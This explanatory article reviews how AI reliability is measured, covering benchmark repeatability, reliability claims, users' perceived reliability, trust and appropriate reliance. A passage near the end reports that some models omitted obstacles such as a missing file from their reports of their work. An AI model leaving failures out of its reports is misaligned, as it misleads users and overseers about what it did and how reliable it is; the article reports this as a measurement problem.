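| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost the same when it has to get the same prompt right four times, so nearly all of its failures recur on the same prompts. It resembles the first agent in the example. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

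Even repeatable failures may be hard for users to avoid. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. Someone who sees a model miscount the mugs in one picture therefore can't assume it will miscount them in a similar one. People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide too. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

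The 86% doesn't apply to everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. It also doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Four people, working without tools, attempted one prompt from each family, and 91% of their answers were right, even after the team had discarded prompts that fewer than three of the four could solve. The team didn't measure how often a person would get all 16 right, but someone who made mistakes at random on 9% of attempts would get all 16 right only about 22% of the time.

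### Is reliability just accuracy under another name?

A model that was always right would also be consistent, and it could truthfully claim complete confidence in every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but they argue that improving accuracy is not enough because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as the example of the two 90% agents shows.

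The team's own scores support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For the Brier metric alone it is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The Brier metric depends on raw accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. An agent that claims complete certainty on every task gets a Brier metric equal to its accuracy, so it could raise its overall reliability score just by getting more tasks right.

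The separate metrics are more useful because they can show a company how similarly accurate agents differ. Two agents on Princeton's dashboard are each right about 50% of the time, but one has an outcome consistency of 0.55 and the other 0.67. The less consistent agent handles reworded instructions better, scoring 0.96 against 0.87.

The results from *Humanity's First Exam* also support both sides. Models that did better on single attempts nearly always did better on the strict measure, so it adds little for ranking models. It is much more useful for deciding whether to leave a model's work unchecked. With 97.8% accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra would get whole families right about 70% of the time if its failures were random, and about 98% of the time if it always failed the same families completely. The actual figure was 92%, which only repeated testing could reveal.

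### What a reliability claim needs

None of these scores is a reliability figure in the engineering sense. Rabanser and colleagues say that the classical definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face or what its operating conditions are. They present their metrics as a first step towards settling these questions. Pan and colleagues are more demanding, holding that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, all for the exact configuration in use. These are hard to provide for a general assistant, which may receive almost any request, but an airline can list the kinds of request its refund agent receives.

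The definition of failure should cover how the agent reached its result. If the refund agent pays the right amount without checking the customer's identity, it has failed, even if the customer was genuine. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success if the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. Kelly and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, because their tasks are harmless and give a model no reason to refuse. If they counted refusals as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% on the strict measure instead of 63.0%.

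For the refund agent, the operating conditions would include the model version, the prompt, the booking software, the kinds of request and any human checking. The evidence would come from tests before launch and records of actual use. The tests should include difficult conditions, such as reworded requests, failing tools and documents containing hidden instructions.

Incident reports alone can't support a reliability claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot wrongly told a customer that bereavement discounts could be claimed after travelling. The case shows that this kind of failure happens and what it can cost, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many similar questions customers asked and how many wrong answers went unreported.

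Pan and colleagues show how much exposure matters, using data from self-driving cars that four companies tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies reported each time a car left autonomous mode, which is called a *disengagement*. Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much further. Waymo's rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high.

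The mileage was also enough to look for improvement over time. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's apparent fall of 2% a month could have been chance, because its monthly counts varied more than expected under a simple model of random events. These rates measure something narrower than safety, since a disengagement is not a crash and a dangerous moment when nobody took over would not appear in the records.

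For an agent, exposure might be the number of requests, hours of work or tool calls. Developers would have to log it along with each failure, its severity and the software version. Pan and colleagues know of no public collection of such records for agents in actual use, so for now most published evidence comes from benchmarks.

Evidence of either kind can become outdated when the model, prompt, tools or reference documents change. *Humanity's First Exam* gives several examples. Between the writing of the questions and the main test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a customer's software could have kept requesting the old model while receiving answers from the new one. Changing the settings can matter as much as changing the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the strict measure at a very high level of reasoning effort and 74.3% at a low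 one. Improvements also make old figures wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7%, while Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

Pan and colleagues recommend treating each change as engineers treat a repair, by recording the new version, retesting whatever the change might affect and comparing failure rates before and after. They would apply the same rule to AI systems that modify themselves, with independent tests of every change the system keeps and human approval for the important ones. This can require a lot of testing. If a supplier replaced the dictation program's model every month and the hospital couldn't show that the old results still applied, the hospital would need 3,000 new error-free orders each month to keep claiming a failure rate below 0.1%.

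## Measuring how reliable users think a system is

Logs don't record what users believe about a system, so someone has to ask them. The wording of the question matters because only some answers can be compared with a measured figure such as the dictation program's 90%. The timing matters too, since one or two recent errors can greatly change a user's answer.

### Ways to ask

The most direct method is to ask users how likely the system is to be right next time. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues in which students identified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right, then used a slider from 0 to 100% to answer "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" Researchers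 can subtract the aid's measured reliability directly from this answer.

Another method is to ask users how accurate the system has been. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) showed people 30 images at a time and then asked how accurate the system had been, without letting them count. One could also ask a doctor how many of the last 30 orders were wrong. These questions measure what users remember, which can differ from what they expect of the next case. A doctor might correctly remember three errors in 30 orders but give the next order a 98% chance of being right because she expects the program to improve, perhaps after a software update.

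With AI assistants, it often makes sense to ask users how confident they are in each answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured people's confidence in a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They define a *calibration gap* as the difference between people's confidence and the model's. This differs from the reliability gap. If an assistant and its user are both 95% confident in its answers but only 80% are right, the calibration gap is zero and the reliability gap is plus 15 points.

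Asking about each answer also shows whether users can tell good answers from bad ones, which an overall estimate can't. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the difference between people and models in this ability a "discrimination gap".

In questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 30 people in a driving simulator with an automated car. As the car approached a junction, it reported whether anyone was about to cross and advised the participant to brake or go on. The car was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. After every drive, participants answered six questions about trust and five about perceived reliability, on scales from 1 to 5.

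The perceived reliability scores averaged about 4.3, 3.7 and 3.0 for the three groups, so the scores were in the correct order. But converting them into percentages would be a mistake. If 1 meant 0% and 5 meant 100%, the car that never made an error would score 83%, and its users would seem to underestimate it by 17 points, when they may only have been reluctant to tick the highest box.

### Calculating the reliability gap

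The reliability gap is the average of users' estimates minus the measured reliability. Both figures must cover the same kind of case under the same conditions and use the same definition of failure. A doctor in a quiet clinic may correctly estimate that the dictation program gets 98% of orders right. Comparing that estimate with the 90% measured in the noisy ward would produce an 8-point gap where none exists. A false gap would also appear if doctors ignored rejected recordings and the engineer counted them as failures.

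Both figures are also uncertain. Suppose 25 doctors on the ward give an average estimate of 96%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of their average is 5 divided by the square root of 25, or 1 point. The measured 90% came from 200 orders and has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the two are independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(1² + 2.1²) ≈ 2.3 points

The gap is therefore plus 6 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test of the program, so testing 2,000 orders would halve the interval, while asking 100 doctors instead of 25 would hardly narrow it.

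An average can also hide large errors. If half the doctors estimate 99% and the other half 81%, the average gap is zero, although every doctor is off by 9 points. The average size of the individual gaps, ignoring their signs, is 9 points here and is worth reporting alongside the ordinary average.

A single answer is a poor guide to what a person thinks. Strickland and colleagues estimate that students' answers varied around their underlying beliefs with a standard deviation of 10 to 21 points, depending on the group. A doctor who says 80% today might well say 90% tomorrow without changing their mind.

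### How beliefs follow experience

The ship experiments show how estimates change as people gain experience. Strickland and colleagues analysed data from 240 of the 260 students who took part, leaving out 20 who seemed not to be giving the question much thought. Each student classified a ship using a set of rules, rated their confidence in the answer, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then saw the right answer and estimated the aid's reliability.

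Nobody warned the students that this reliability would change. In Experiment 1, which had 120 ships, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for another over the first 40 ships, then 75% for both groups. In Experiment 2, which had 160 ships, reliability stayed at 75% for one group and switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for the other two. In Experiment 3, the students heard at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable. It was right on 90% of the first 40 ships, then on 70%, 50% or 30% of the next 40, and on 90% of the last 80.

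On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true figure but never fully caught up with it. The latest result had a particularly large effect, with estimates higher just after the aid had been right and lower just after it had been wrong.

In these experiments, that reaction was a mistake. Hutchinson and colleagues had fixed the number of correct answers in each block of eight or ten ships, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right. In a block of ten with exactly one error, for example, every answer after the error had to be correct. Outside the laboratory, reacting to recent results can be sensible, because after a sensor breaks or someone attacks the system, its earlier good record is a poor guide to its current reliability.

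### A two-speed model of learning

Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how the students might have formed their estimates. A simple one is the *delta rule*, in which each result moves the belief part of the way towards what just happened:

new belief = old belief + α × (result − old belief)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the belief moves.

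The model that fitted best overall runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The user normally goes by the slow estimate. When the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed, the user switches to the fast one. For the Experiment 1 group that began with the more reliable aid, the average slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.31. With these values, a user who starts with an estimate of 90% would respond to two errors and then a correct answer as follows.

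| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | User's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Error | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| Error | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Correct | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

One error lowers the belief only slightly, but a second in a row lowers it to 38%. A single correct answer then raises it to 85%. If the aid really is 90% reliable, the reliability gap goes from zero to minus 3, minus 52 and minus 5 points within three uses. A survey taken just after a bad run could therefore make users look far more distrustful than they usually are. Researchers can guard against this by asking on several occasions and recording what the system had just done.

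A single learning rate couldn't reproduce both patterns in the data. A rate high enough to match the strong reaction to the latest result made earlier results lose their influence on the simulated beliefs too quickly. The slow rule explains why beliefs lag behind changes in reliability. If a user believes an aid is 95% reliable and its actual reliability drops to 55%, the slow rule's estimate will still average about 67% after 40 more cases.

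Strickland and colleagues also tried a model in which users weigh all their experience equally, which would be correct if reliability never changed. After 40 cases at 95% reliability and 40 at 55%, such a user would estimate about 75%. This model fitted few of the students because it can't produce a strong reaction to the latest result.

The two-speed model did best in seven of the eight groups, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It did worse in the eighth because of one student with unusual answers. But among the 83% of students for whom one of the models was clearly better than the rest, the two-speed model was best for between 17% and 48%, depending on the group. A single delta rule fitted some students better. Others seemed to keep the same belief until the evidence against it had built up, and then change it in one step.

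Some students' answers showed no sign of learning. In the group whose aid dropped only from 90% to 70%, a model with no learning was the best fit for 47% of the students for whom one model clearly fit best. Some of them may not have been trying. The two-speed model therefore describes the average of a group reasonably well but doesn't reliably predict how a particular user will react.

The students in the experiments may also have been more attentive than people would be at work, because they had only one task, saw the right answer every time and had to give an estimate after every ship. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's results and rely on their earlier judgement. The slider also returned to 50% before each question, which may have shifted some answers towards the middle.

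### When trust does not follow reliability

Trust ratings can follow quite a different pattern from these percentage estimates. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) asked 80 people recruited online to judge whether orange or blue filled more of an image split 51 to 49 between the two. An automated aid recommended an answer for each of 300 images, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. After every ten images, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system".

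One group started with an aid that was always right and ended with one no better than a coin toss, while the other group's aid improved until it was always right. Overall, the aid was right on 75% of the images for both groups. Trust didn't change significantly in either group as the aid got better or worse, and the group that started with the perfect version trusted it more throughout, even after its aid had become the less accurate one.

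Participants' accuracy did rise and fall with the aid's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli interpret as a sign of complacency. We would expect this pattern from people who accept most of the aid's answers, because someone who accepts all of them will be right exactly as often as the aid, even without learning anything about it.

An earlier experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) used a similar task without feedback. It measured reliance directly, as how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. Trust was flat again, but switching tended to increase as the aid improved and decrease as it got worse. The evidence is modest because neither trend was statistically significant by itself, although the difference between them was.

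Even without feedback, participants could have learned something about the aid's reliability from how often it agreed with them. Someone who classifies 70% of images correctly when working alone will agree with a perfect aid on 70% of images and with a coin-tossing aid on 50%.

These two experiments leave open whether people can learn how reliable an aid is, because participants never had to estimate its reliability as a percentage. A participant might have noticed that the aid was now right only 60% of the time and still marked the same point on the trust scale. Trust ratings also do change in some cases. Yang and colleagues found that they moved after individual successes and failures, and *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that participants trusted a high-reliability aid more than a low-reliability one.

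### Is trust just perceived reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether trust is more than perceived reliability. Treating them as the same makes measurement easier. Honeycutt and colleagues use estimated accuracy as an indirect measure of trust, although they also give participants a trust questionnaire. Strickland and colleagues call perceived reliability an especially important part of trust. Lee and See's definition of trust is wider still, since it covers how a system works and why its designers built it.

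The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* quotes two different definitions of trust. One describes it as confidence, based on past interactions, that automation will do what the user expects and benefit them, which is close to a forecast of reliability. The other describes it as a measurable attitude that determines how much people rely on automation. Holland and colleagues report that reliance changed while trust stayed the same, which would be impossible if trust were by definition whatever determines reliance.

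One way to settle the question would be to find something that affects trust without affecting perceived reliability. Li and colleagues seem at first to have found one in the type of error the car could make. Participants trusted the car slightly more on drives where it could give a false alarm than on drives where it could miss something, with average scores of 3.57 and 3.46, but Li and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived reliability.

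But the averages in the paper also show a difference in perceived reliability, of about 0.17 points, which is in the same direction as the difference in trust and larger. The statistics are also doubtful, because the paper reports the same test value, 2.844, for this effect on trust and for another effect, but lists the first as significant and the second as non-significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that trust and perceived reliability change independently.

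The flat ratings in Holland and Neyedli's experiment are better evidence for the wider view, but they would be much stronger evidence if participants had also estimated the aid's accuracy. Until more researchers ask the same people both questions, it is safest to report the answers separately and calculate the reliability gap only from percentages.

### What people expect beforehand

What people hear about a system before using it can affect their estimates of its reliability for days. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2016), Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave everyone an aid that was right 75% of the time, but introduced it as 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Participants used it while doing a second task, over two days in one experiment and four in another. At first, their expectations matched the figure they had heard. After the first day, estimates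 from those who had heard 90% did not differ from the true figure, but those who had heard 60% underestimated the aid's reliability until the end.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* that the people who heard the correct figure of 75% also underestimated the aid. The 90% group may therefore have been accurate because two errors cancelled out: an overly favourable introduction and a general tendency to estimate too low.

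The lasting effect of the 60% introduction is hard to reconcile with the learning rates from the ship experiments. At the slow rate of 0.03, a starting belief keeps only about 5% of its weight after 100 cases, so an initial error of 15 points should shrink to less than 1 point. The second task may have left participants with too little attention to keep track of the aid's results, which could explain the difference.

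The false introductions made little difference to how people used the aid. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar result by Merritt and colleagues, who found no evidence that people did the task better or caught more failures if they adjusted their view of the aid's reliability as the aid changed. A survey can therefore show a gap between perceived and measured reliability that has no visible effect on behaviour.

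Many people also seem to expect automation to be perfect. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason people often underestimate imperfect aids, because they then give each error too much weight. The two-speed model may explain how. If a user's belief starts at 90%, one error lowers it to 87%. If it starts at 100%, one error puts the slow estimate at 97% and the fast one at 65%. The 32-point difference is just over the threshold, so the user's belief drops to 65%. This calculation uses average values, and a slightly higher threshold would remove the effect.

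Describing the same reliability in positive or negative terms had no detectable effect in Li and colleagues' simulator experiment. Before each drive, participants read a description of the system such as "relatively high chance of driving task success" or "relatively low chance of driving task failure". Perceived reliability averaged 3.68 after the positive wording and 3.66 after the negative one, and the wording had no significant effect on trust or on how often people followed the advice. With only 30 participants, some of whom said they hadn't noticed the difference, the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. It also described reliability only in words, so it doesn't show whether "95% correct" and "wrong one time in 20" would produce different estimates.

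### Errors that users notice and errors they miss

Zhang and colleagues cite Madhavan and colleagues (2006), among others, for the finding that a system's failures on easy tasks lower users' trust and reliance more than failures on hard tasks do, because users notice failures on easy tasks more readily.

This reaction is often reasonable with human colleagues, since someone who can't do simple sums will probably struggle with calculus. But *Humanity's First Exam* shows that AI models don't follow the same order of difficulty, so a user who sees a model miscount coffee mugs may wrongly conclude that it can't be trusted with logic.

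Honeycutt and colleagues found that people's estimates of a system's accuracy can rise or fall while its actual accuracy stays the same. Their simulated systems were right 80% of the time in every round. In Experiment 1, 107 people checked whether a system had found the human faces in photographs, and their estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. In Experiment 2, 144 people checked whether a system had correctly classified passages as coming from history or computer science textbooks, and their estimates rose from each round to the next. Experiment 3 repeated the textbook task with 94 students and varied the order of the passages, and estimates rose again.

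Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that mistakes about faces are obvious, whereas in the textbook task people also had to judge which words best indicated the subject, and may gradually have come to accept the system's choices. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of cases and the explanations on screen, so this remains a guess. According to the paper's abstract, correcting the system's mistakes about faces lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but Experiment 1 found no significant effect on either. It found only that people who corrected the mistakes themselves were more likely to think the system had got worse.

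Studies usually find that people overestimate how reliable language models are. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A long, fluent explanation gives readers more to agree with, but they may have no way to check it.

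This seems to contradict studies in which people underestimate imperfect aids. The results probably differ because experimenters in those studies often show participants every error, while someone reading an assistant's answer usually has to find the errors alone.

AI agents can make this harder by leaving their failures out of their reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, these models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests didn't measure what users believed, but a user who never learns of an obstacle has no reason to lower their estimate of the system's reliability.

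If a system fails on a fraction f of cases and the user notices a fraction s of the failures, the system will appear to be right on 1 − fs of cases. For example, if it fails on 10% of cases and the user notices 40% of the failures, its apparent reliability is 96%, 6 points above the actual 90%. This gap exists even if the user keeps perfect count of the errors they notice and never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. More experience won't close it if the user keeps noticing the same fraction of failures.

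An audit can show how much of a user's overestimate comes from unnoticed errors and how much from poor judgement. Suppose a doctor estimates that the dictation program is 99% reliable, having noticed 4 errors in the last 100 orders, and an auditor finds 10 errors in the same orders. The doctor's estimate is 9 points above the audited reliability of 90%. Errors the doctor missed account for 6 of those points, and the other 3 come from rating the program higher than even the noticed errors justify.

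### Authority, colleagues and professional identity

Users also form opinions of a system from the people around them and from how it presents its advice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a health question. One version gave only the advice. Others attributed it to a percentage of local health workers, to a particular colleague, or to health department guidelines.

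Each worker considered four answers and said whether they would follow the advice. Half of the answers were wrong. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and others were contested, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. The table shows how often the workers said they would follow the advice.

| Source of the advice | Routine, right | Routine, wrong | Contested, right | Contested, wrong |
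|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| Percentage of colleagues | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| A colleague's story | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

The workers accepted wrong advice almost every time when it came as a colleague's story, but nearly always rejected it when it came from the health department, while still accepting most of the department's correct advice. Yet they much preferred the version with colleagues' stories, which won 53 of its 61 comparisons with other versions, while the health department version won 11.

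Interviews suggested some reasons. Several workers said the official tone reminded them of their training and made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew. One worker doubted a false claim that children who miss a measles and rubella vaccination at nine months should not have it later. The worker accepted it anyway because a colleague had supposedly given the same advice, and thought it might be a new rule.

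There may also be a simpler explanation. A worker who knows the official guidelines can tell that a statement about them is false, but would find it much harder to contradict a story about what a colleague did, because the colleague may really have done it.

Each percentage is based on only 11 to 21 decisions, but the contrast is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. Across both kinds of question, workers followed 34 of 36 wrong answers that came as a colleague's story and 2 of 25 that came from the health department. Workers couldn't ask the mock-ups follow-up questions. The study measured decisions, not estimates of accuracy, so it can't be used to calculate a reliability gap. It also doesn't show that official language would protect people who don't already know the guidelines.

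In the study's pilot, Wadhwa and colleagues found that group sessions silenced quieter workers and encouraged the rest to conform, so they interviewed everyone individually. Individual interviews don't remove the influence of earlier conversations, though. If 25 doctors all repeat their head of department's opinion of the dictation program, the hospital has learned only what one person thinks, and the standard error calculated earlier will be much too small.

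Experienced staff may judge a system against their own skill. Researchers observed 21 British rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience of a program that sets train routes automatically. The signallers agreed that the program performed well in normal running but thought it did badly during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves. Even so, only one chose to work without it. Most left it on and stepped in when they thought it necessary.

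The signallers who stepped in least rated their understanding of the program and their overall trust in it higher. They also gave higher ratings on one statement about reliability, but not on any about competence. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more than reliability for trust in real safety-critical systems.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. All the signallers used the same kind of program, so its actual reliability can't have varied enough between them to explain why they differed. Laboratory studies find large effects of reliability partly because experimenters vary it on purpose. The sample was also small, and the signallers who stepped in least may have understood the program better because they spent more time watching it work.

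Still, the signallers' answers show why one percentage may not be enough for expert users. A signaller who expects the program to work in normal running and fail during disruption knows something useful that an overall estimate would hide. It is better to ask for an estimate for each situation and compare it with the reliability measured there.

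## Working out how much reliance is right

A clerk who approves 1,000 invoices without opening them may be using the program that filled them in appropriately, depending on how well the clerk would have done without it, what a mistake costs and how long checking takes. Anyone who says a user relies too much or too little needs to work out how much reliance would have been right. Neville Moray similarly objected to researchers calling operators complacent without establishing how often they should have looked.

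### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a program reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts in a company's accounts. An error that nobody notices costs the company $500 on average, and checking an entry takes $4 of a clerk's time. If nobody checks, the average loss per invoice is the program's failure rate times $500. If the clerk checks every entry and catches every error, the cost is $4 per invoice. The clerk should therefore check when

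(1 − reliability) × loss from an undetected error > cost of a check

The clerk should check invoices if reliability is below 99.2%, the point at which checking and not checking cost the same. Unchecked errors cost $10 per invoice at 98% reliability, which justifies checking, but only $2.50 at 99.5%, which does not.

The clerk has to decide using perceived reliability, which may be wrong. If the program is 98% reliable and the clerk believes it is 99.5% reliable, the clerk won't check, and the company loses an average of $10 per invoice instead of spending $4 on a check. The mistaken belief costs $6 per invoice. If the program is 99.5% reliable and the clerk believes it is 98% reliable, the company pays $4 for a check that saves only $2.50 on average, and loses $1.50.

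But overestimating reliability isn't always the more expensive mistake. If a check cost $9, the same overestimate would cost $1 per invoice and the same underestimate $6.50. A clerk who thinks the 98% program is only 90% reliable has a much larger reliability gap, minus 8 points, but the mistake costs nothing because the clerk still makes the right decision to check.

Real checks miss some errors. At 98% reliability, a clerk who catches 90% of errors saves $9 per invoice, but one who catches 30% saves only $3, which is less than the check costs. Checking can also introduce errors. If the clerk wrongly changes 1% of the correct entries, the new errors cost $4.90 per invoice, which uses up most of the better clerk's savings.

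An average reliability can also hide cases that need different treatment. Suppose the program is 99.5% reliable on typed invoices and 84.5% reliable on handwritten ones, which make up a tenth of the total. Its overall reliability is still 98%, but the clerk should now check only the handwritten ones. The average cost per invoice falls from $4 to $2.65.

People's actual decisions seem to depend on similar quantities. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and the stakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports that people are less likely to over-rely when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email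 to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

Someone who accepts a wrong answer about a tweet may therefore be following the checking rule. This makes many experiments hard to interpret, because 20 of the 22 in the review used crowd workers or other lay people, often on tasks where they had little at stake.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Experimenters rarely quantify the harm that errors cause. They more often report the share of wrong advice that people accept (the overreliance rate) and the share of right advice that people reject (the underreliance rate).

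Suppose an aid advises a user on 1,000 decisions with two options each, and 90% of its advice is right. The user accepts 95% of the 900 right recommendations and 40% of the 100 wrong ones. That gives 855 correct decisions from accepting right advice and 60 from rejecting wrong advice, since the only other option is then the right one. The user is right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the aid alone.

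An overreliance rate of 40% sounds alarming, but lowering it could make matters worse. Suppose a warning makes the user more sceptical, so that they accept only 10% of wrong advice but also only 80% of right advice. Their overreliance rate has fallen by three quarters, while their accuracy has dropped to 81%. In general,

final accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

where r is the aid's reliability, a is the share of right advice accepted and w is the share of wrong advice accepted. With a 90% reliable aid, rejecting one more percentage point of the right advice does nine times as much damage as accepting one more point of the wrong advice, if all errors are equally harmful.

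Neither rate shows whether the aid helped, because that also depends on how accurate the user would have been alone.

Definitions of overreliance also tend to confuse bad decisions with bad luck. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as relying on a language model beyond its "warranted capabilities", and describe this as accepting incorrect outputs or delegating decisions inappropriately. But the clerk who sensibly doesn't check a 99.5% reliable program will still accept one wrong entry in 200, because there is no way to know which entries are wrong without checking them.

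### A test that sensible users fail

Dzindolet and colleagues count it as misuse when people make more errors after wrong advice than after right advice. The user in the example is more accurate than the aid but still counts as misusing it, with errors on 40% of decisions after wrong advice and 5% after right advice.

Following a good aid produces this pattern. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone and can't tell which recommendations are wrong should follow a 90% reliable aid every time. They will then err after every wrong recommendation and never after a right one, which is the worst possible result on the test. If they ignored the aid, they would pass, because they would err on 20% of decisions whether the recommendation was right or wrong, but they would be right 10 percentage points less often.

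People who ignore the aid can still fail the test. A blurred photograph, for example, may lead both the aid and the person to the wrong answer, so people may make more errors on the cases the aid gets wrong even if they never see its advice.

A better test compares people's errors with and without the aid on the same cases. If the user in the example would make errors on 20% of both kinds of case when working alone, wrong advice adds 20 errors over 100 decisions and right advice prevents 135 over 900, so the aid prevents 115 errors overall. This comparison is closer to Dzindolet and colleagues' own standard, under which relying on an aid is misuse only if the person would do better alone.

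### Three ways to score the same user

Researchers have asked people for an answer before showing them the aid's advice, to try to separate the aid's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments. Four experiments showed the advice from the start, and some of these used both procedures.

The review describes three ways of scoring the results. The *traditional* view uses only the advice and the final answer. The *appropriateness* view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. The *dominance* view, from Cabitza and colleagues in the same year, measures whether the technology's influence on the person was helpful or harmful. Ten of the experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

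The table applies them to the same user, whose first answers were right 80% of the time. It assumes that the user's errors are independent of the aid's and that the user never changes an answer the aid agrees with.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 720 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
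| Wrong | Right | Right | 135 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 45 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
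| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Half of the 40 wrong recommendations that the user accepted matched an answer the user had already given. Under the traditional view, these 20 cases still count as over-reliance. The appropriateness view excludes them and uses two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the user switched to the aid's answer when only the aid was right, here 135 of 180 cases, or 75%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the user kept their own answer when only they were right, here 60 of 80 cases, also 75%.

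These rates describe the user's judgement better, but one can't calculate accuracy from them without also knowing how often each situation arises. Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may defend it. Many working systems show their advice immediately, without asking for one first.

Researchers also calculate measures with the same name differently. The main text of the review describes over-reliance as agreeing with incorrect advice, which gives 40 cases out of 100, or 40%. The formula in its appendix counts only right answers that the user changed to wrong ones, and divides them by all cases of initial disagreement. That gives 20 out of 260, or 8%. Under-reliance is 5% as a share of all right advice and 17% with the appendix's formula. This user's main problem therefore appears to be over-reliance under the first method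 but under-reliance under the second.

Final accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis object that these last two measures don't show whether reliance was appropriate, since someone can agree with right or wrong advice. They want researchers to adopt standard measures and to study under-reliance as carefully as over-reliance.

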